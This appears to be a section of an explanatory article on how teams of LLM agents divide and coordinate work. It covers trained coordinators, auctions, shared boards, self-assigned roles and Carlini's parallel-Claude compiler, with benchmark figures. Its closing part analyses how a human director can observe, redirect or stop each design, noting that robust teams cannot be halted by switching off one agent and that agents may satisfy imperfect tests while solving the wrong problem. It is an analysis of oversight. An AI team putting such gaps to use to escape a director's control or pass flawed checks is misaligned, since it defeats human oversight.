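Without the reward for starting workers, the coordinator may settle into doing everything itself before it learns when a team helps. But this reward alone would teach it to start many workers needlessly, so it also earns a reward for subtasks that workers finish. The researchers gradually reduce λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training the reward depends only on the quality of the result.

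They also limit what they call critical steps, the longest chain of steps that have to happen one after another:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (coordinator's steps + slowest worker's steps)

Suppose the coordinator takes one step to start three workers, who need 4, 6 and 20 steps, and one more step to merge their results. The run has 1 + 20 + 1 = 22 critical steps. If the coordinator divides the same 30 steps of work evenly, each worker needs 10 and the run has 12 critical steps. The limit therefore favours dividing work evenly.

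But it does not limit total computation. If the coordinator added 20 unnecessary workers with ten steps each, the run would still have 12 critical steps, but the total would rise from 32 steps to 232.

| Test | One agent | Agent swarm |
| :- | :- | :- |
| BrowseComp, finding obscure facts | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch, collecting many facts | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Internal test of large tasks | 41.6 | 58.3 |

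The internal test contains tasks that the Kimi Team designed to reward parallel work. On BrowseComp, the single agent's score rises to 74.9 if it discards old history when its context gets too long, which cuts the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. Much of the swarm's advantage seems to come from keeping each context short, which a single agent can partly do alone.

The gain in speed may be more important. The swarm took from a third to less than a quarter of the single agent's time to reach a given score on WideSearch. Kimi's website gives the same range as a reduction in critical steps, which is not quite the same measure because some steps take longer than others. The comparison leaves out token use, so a buyer cannot tell what the extra speed costs.

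Judging a whole run by its result still makes it hard to tell which of the coordinator's decisions helped. *E³-Orch* (2026) divides the work into milestones and gives the coordinator credit for each one. In the bus example, a coordinator could earn credit for finding a reliable traffic count even if the team misinterpreted that count in the finished briefing.

None of this training removes central control. The puppeteer decides every step, and Kimi's coordinator still creates the workers and merges their results. The builder now conveys their judgement about when to split a task through training. If the official thinks the coordinator starts too many workers, she can tell it to use fewer, but a lasting change may require more training.

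### Coordinating only during training

Another method, centralised training with decentralised execution, uses a central component only during training. Researchers often use it to train robots and game-playing programs. The training software has access to every agent's observations and actions, but once trained, each agent acts on its own observations.

In a common version, agent *i* has a policy πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ), which gives the probability of each action aᵢ given the agent's observations oᵢ. A shared critic, Q(s, a₁, …, aₙ), estimates the value of the agents' combined actions in world state *s*. Training uses these estimates to improve every policy. Each policy takes only its own agent's observations as input, so the builder can remove the critic after training.

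For example, two search agents may tend to open the same popular evaluation of free buses. Neither can tell from its own observations that the other has already read it. The critic takes both agents' actions as input and assigns a low value to duplicate searches. After many training runs, one agent may start with official statistics and the other with academic studies, without exchanging a message.

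As in Bernstein and colleagues' model, neither agent can respond to an unexpected finding that only the other has seen. The learned division of labour may also fail on requests unlike those in the training. Because the finished team has no coordinator, the official has to send any correction to every agent.

### Auctions for tasks

Agents can also divide the work while they are running, without one agent assigning all of it. Reid Smith proposed a method for this in *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980). An agent with a task announces it, along with who may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding ends. Other agents bid, and the announcer chooses a winner and becomes the manager of that task only. The winner can split the task and announce the parts, so an agent may be a manager in one contract and a worker in another.

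Suppose one agent receives the official's request and announces two tasks. Agents A and B estimate how long each would take them.

| Task | Agent A | Agent B |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Find traffic counts | 10 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Find the costs | 12 minutes | 40 minutes |

The manager auctions the traffic counts first, and A wins with the shorter time. In the second auction, for the costs, A offers 22 minutes because it has to finish the traffic counts first. B offers 40 minutes, so A wins again and B does nothing. If A had taken the costs and B the traffic counts, both results would have been ready in 12 minutes. A planner who saw all four estimates at once would have noticed this, but a manager who awards one task at a time may not.

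Auctions also need more messages. A coordinator that can choose an agent without asking for bids sends one assignment and receives one result. If an agent instead announces a task to nine others and four of them bid, the team exchanges fifteen messages: nine announcements, four bids, one award and one result. However, with an auction, no agent needs to keep an up-to-date list of what the others can do, and a busy agent can decline to bid.

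Bids are useful only if they are accurate. In Smith's sensor-network example, a bid could describe a sensor's position and equipment, which the manager could compare directly. A language model that bids on a research task has to estimate its own ability, and one that overestimates it would win work it does badly. A builder could correct for this by adjusting each bid based on the agent's earlier results.

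The contract net divides control between the rules of the auction and many temporary managers. Each manager is still a small coordinator, and if it writes a misleading announcement, the winning bidder may do the wrong work.

### A board where agents volunteer

Designs with a shared board do not need bidding. In the blackboard systems of classical AI, such as the speech recognition program Hearsay-II, independent modules monitored a shared store of partial solutions and added to it when they could. A control mechanism still selected which module to activate next.

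*LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adapts this design to questions whose answers lie in a large collection of files. Software groups the files by name and gives each group to a helper agent, which examines some of its files in advance. When the main agent needs data, it posts a request on the board without naming a helper, and each helper decides whether it can contribute. In one example, three of eight helpers replied, and together they identified all the files needed to answer the question.

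The replies go to a separate board that only the main agent can read, so helpers cannot copy each other's mistakes or build on each other's findings. In the bus example, the worker with the passenger survey would still not learn about the parking charges unless the main agent mentioned them in a request.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same agents with direct assignment, where the main agent had to choose helpers by name. The table shows average success on three sets of questions.

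| Language model | Direct assignment | Shared board |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion parameters | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 27.6% | 31.4% |

The board did better than direct assignment with all four models. In a sample of 50 questions, it took about as long but cost 1.8 times as much per question. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, its success rate was only 1.19 times as high, so each right answer cost roughly 1.5 times as much.

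Salemi and colleagues found larger relative gains on larger collections, where a main agent is less likely to know which helper has the right file. They report an improvement of 211 per cent on astronomy questions, which drew on 1,556 files. But their table gives scores of 8.5 per cent with direct assignment and 18.0 per cent with the board, which is an improvement of 112 per cent.

Some of the gain may come simply from sending every request to all the helpers. An evaluator could test whether volunteering matters by having the main agent send each request to every helper and require all of them to answer.

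The main agent in this system is still a coordinator, because it decides what to request, which replies to use and when to finish. The only decision it no longer makes is which helper to use, and it had less information for that decision than for any of the others.

### Agents that choose their own roles

Other designs have no permanent coordinator. In *AgentNet* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), each agent decides whether to carry out a task it receives, split it or forward it to another agent, a decision a coordinator would otherwise make. Agents remember earlier tasks, and successful cooperation strengthens the links between them. Its creators call the system fully decentralised, but Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, describes it as still centralised.

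Dochkina compared one centralised arrangement with three that give agents more freedom. A language model scored every solution for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness, with possible totals from 0.25 to 1. The first column of scores comes from a pilot with eight agents on GPT-4.1 mini, and the second comes from 16 agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Arrangement | How agents get their roles | Pilot | Later test |
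| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles, and the others then work in parallel | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Fixed order | Each agent reads all the finished work before it, then chooses a role or sits out | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Announced intentions | All agents announce the role they want, then decide | 0.510 | – |
| Shared memory | All agents decide at once, knowing only the roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 | – |

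Agents that took turns in a fixed order did best in both tests, and they also beat the coordinator with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. The most independent agents, which chose their roles simultaneously and often chose the same ones, did worst. In the pilot, they were well behind the coordinator. Removing the hierarchy helped only when the agents took turns in a fixed order instead.

The coordinator in this experiment was also weak. It assigned the roles in a single call and never read the results, so it could not correct a mistake, merge the findings or start another round. In the fixed order, every agent could build on the finished work of earlier agents. The difference may therefore be due more to the benefit of reading completed work than to the harm done by a coordinator.

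A chain of agents that use the same model and read everything written so far also resembles one agent that keeps revising its own work. The experiment did not test a single agent with the same number of calls, so it cannot show whether separate agents were necessary. It also used artificial tasks. In the later test, which another language model judged, the lead of 0.108 amounts to 1.7 points out of 16.

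The fixed order is slow as well. If all calls take equally long, 16 agents take as long as 16 consecutive calls, while a coordinator with parallel workers takes as long as two. Each agent also reads all the outputs before its own, for a total of 120 readings (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 15). Dochkina suggests letting small groups work in parallel and showing each group what the previous ones produced. With groups of four, the same team would take as long as four consecutive calls.

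Letting agents choose their own roles did not help every model. In a separate test with eight agents, it raised the score slightly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 0.574 to 0.594, but lowered it with GLM-5, from 0.574 to 0.519. One possible reason is that Claude more often detected when it had nothing to add. It sat out 8.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.8 per cent for GLM-5.

More agents did not help either. On simple tasks, teams of 64 scored 0.964 and teams of 256 scored 0.967, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 45 per cent of the agents in the largest teams took no part. Dochkina counts this as a saving but also reports that the larger team cost 4.6 times as much.

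### Reaching agreement in a growing network

In Dochkina's fixed order, each agent can read all the earlier work. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that can write only to their neighbours in a network. They have to solve problems from distributed computing, such as agreeing on one value, electing a leader or choosing colours so that no two neighbours match. The strongest models often succeeded in small networks, but results got worse as the networks grew. The largest tests used 100 agents.

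Part of the difficulty is the distance information must travel. In a ring of 100 agents that each write to two neighbours, information needs 50 rounds to reach the opposite side. If one agent omits a detail when passing information on, the agents beyond it may never receive that detail. Choosing colours needs less communication because each agent can check for conflicts with its neighbours, although changing a colour to avoid one conflict may create another.

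The models in the test are now old, and newer ones may pass on messages more reliably, but a message would still need the same number of rounds to cross the ring. Kim and colleagues' decentralised teams, which came close to centralised ones on financial questions, were small enough for every agent to talk to every other.

### A compiler built without a coordinator

In the most ambitious trial without a coordinating agent, the agents coordinated through a shared program instead of direct messages. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, describes how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, which turns source code into instructions for a processor.

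Each agent had its own copy of the program and chose its own tasks. To claim a task, it added a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the software that combined their changes, made the second agent choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the latest changes from the others, uploaded its own and removed its claim. A new session then began with a fresh context.

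The agents wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000. It could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, but it still had to call GCC, an established compiler, for one part of the code that starts Linux on ordinary PC processors. The agents' compiler also produced less efficient programs than GCC did, even with GCC's optimisations switched off.

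The agents could easily work in parallel while many separate tests were failing, because each could pick a different one. But Linux was one enormous test, so every agent ran into the same fault, repaired it and overwrote the others' repairs. As a result, sixteen agents achieved no more than one.

Carlini solved the problem by changing the test to compile most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, so different agents could work on different faults. In effect, Carlini had divided the task through the test, as a coordinator would have done.

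Near the end, new features often broke older ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks on changes. Approval was therefore partly central too, although software gave it. He also warns that the tests have to be almost perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. Given the official's briefing, for example, sixteen agents could write confidently about towns with good railways without failing any test.

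Cursor's twenty equal agents had also used locks, but spent most of their time waiting. Carlini's agents ran on a different model, used Git to handle competing claims, and had GCC as a reliable standard to work towards. Nobody has tested these differences separately, so it is unclear which of them mattered. There was also no run with a coordinator, or with a single agent given the same $20,000.

### What a director can still do

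Like the benchmarks described earlier, these trials mostly score finished work, not how controllable the teams are. The table shows what each mechanism offers a director, assuming the software keeps full records.

| Design | Where to see the work | How to redirect it | How to stop it | How to trace a result |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Trained coordinator | In its assignments | Tell the coordinator | Stop the coordinator and its workers | Follow the assignments, though the reasons for them may be hidden |
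| Auction | In announcements and awards | Cancel contracts and announce new tasks | Stop the workers in every chain of contracts | Follow the contracts |
| Shared board | In requests and replies | Change the next request | Close the board and stop helpers still at work | Match replies to requests |
| Fixed order | In one growing record | Tell the next agent | Do not start the next agent | Read the contributions in order |
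| Shared program with locks | In claims and changes | Change the instructions or tests | Stop every session and prevent new ones | Search the history of changes |

The fixed order is the easiest of these designs to control because only one agent works at a time and a correction reaches the next agent immediately. Running one agent at a time also makes it slow. If the agents worked in parallel groups, the official would have to redirect or stop a whole group instead of one agent.

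With a shared program, she can change the instructions in one place, but agents that have already started may not read them until their next session. If sixteen agents work in half-hour sessions, each has an average of 15 minutes left when she changes the goal, so the team could spend four hours of agent time on outdated work. Software that interrupts all the sessions would avoid this but leave half-finished changes.

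Dochkina comes closest to testing redirection. Her experiment included sudden changes in rules and priorities, as well as the loss of agents. She reports that quality recovered within one round after she removed agents or replaced a quarter of them with a different model, but she gives no separate result for the changed priorities. A team that continues smoothly after losing its most connected agent is robust against accidents, but this also means that a director who wants to stop the team cannot rely on switching off one agent.
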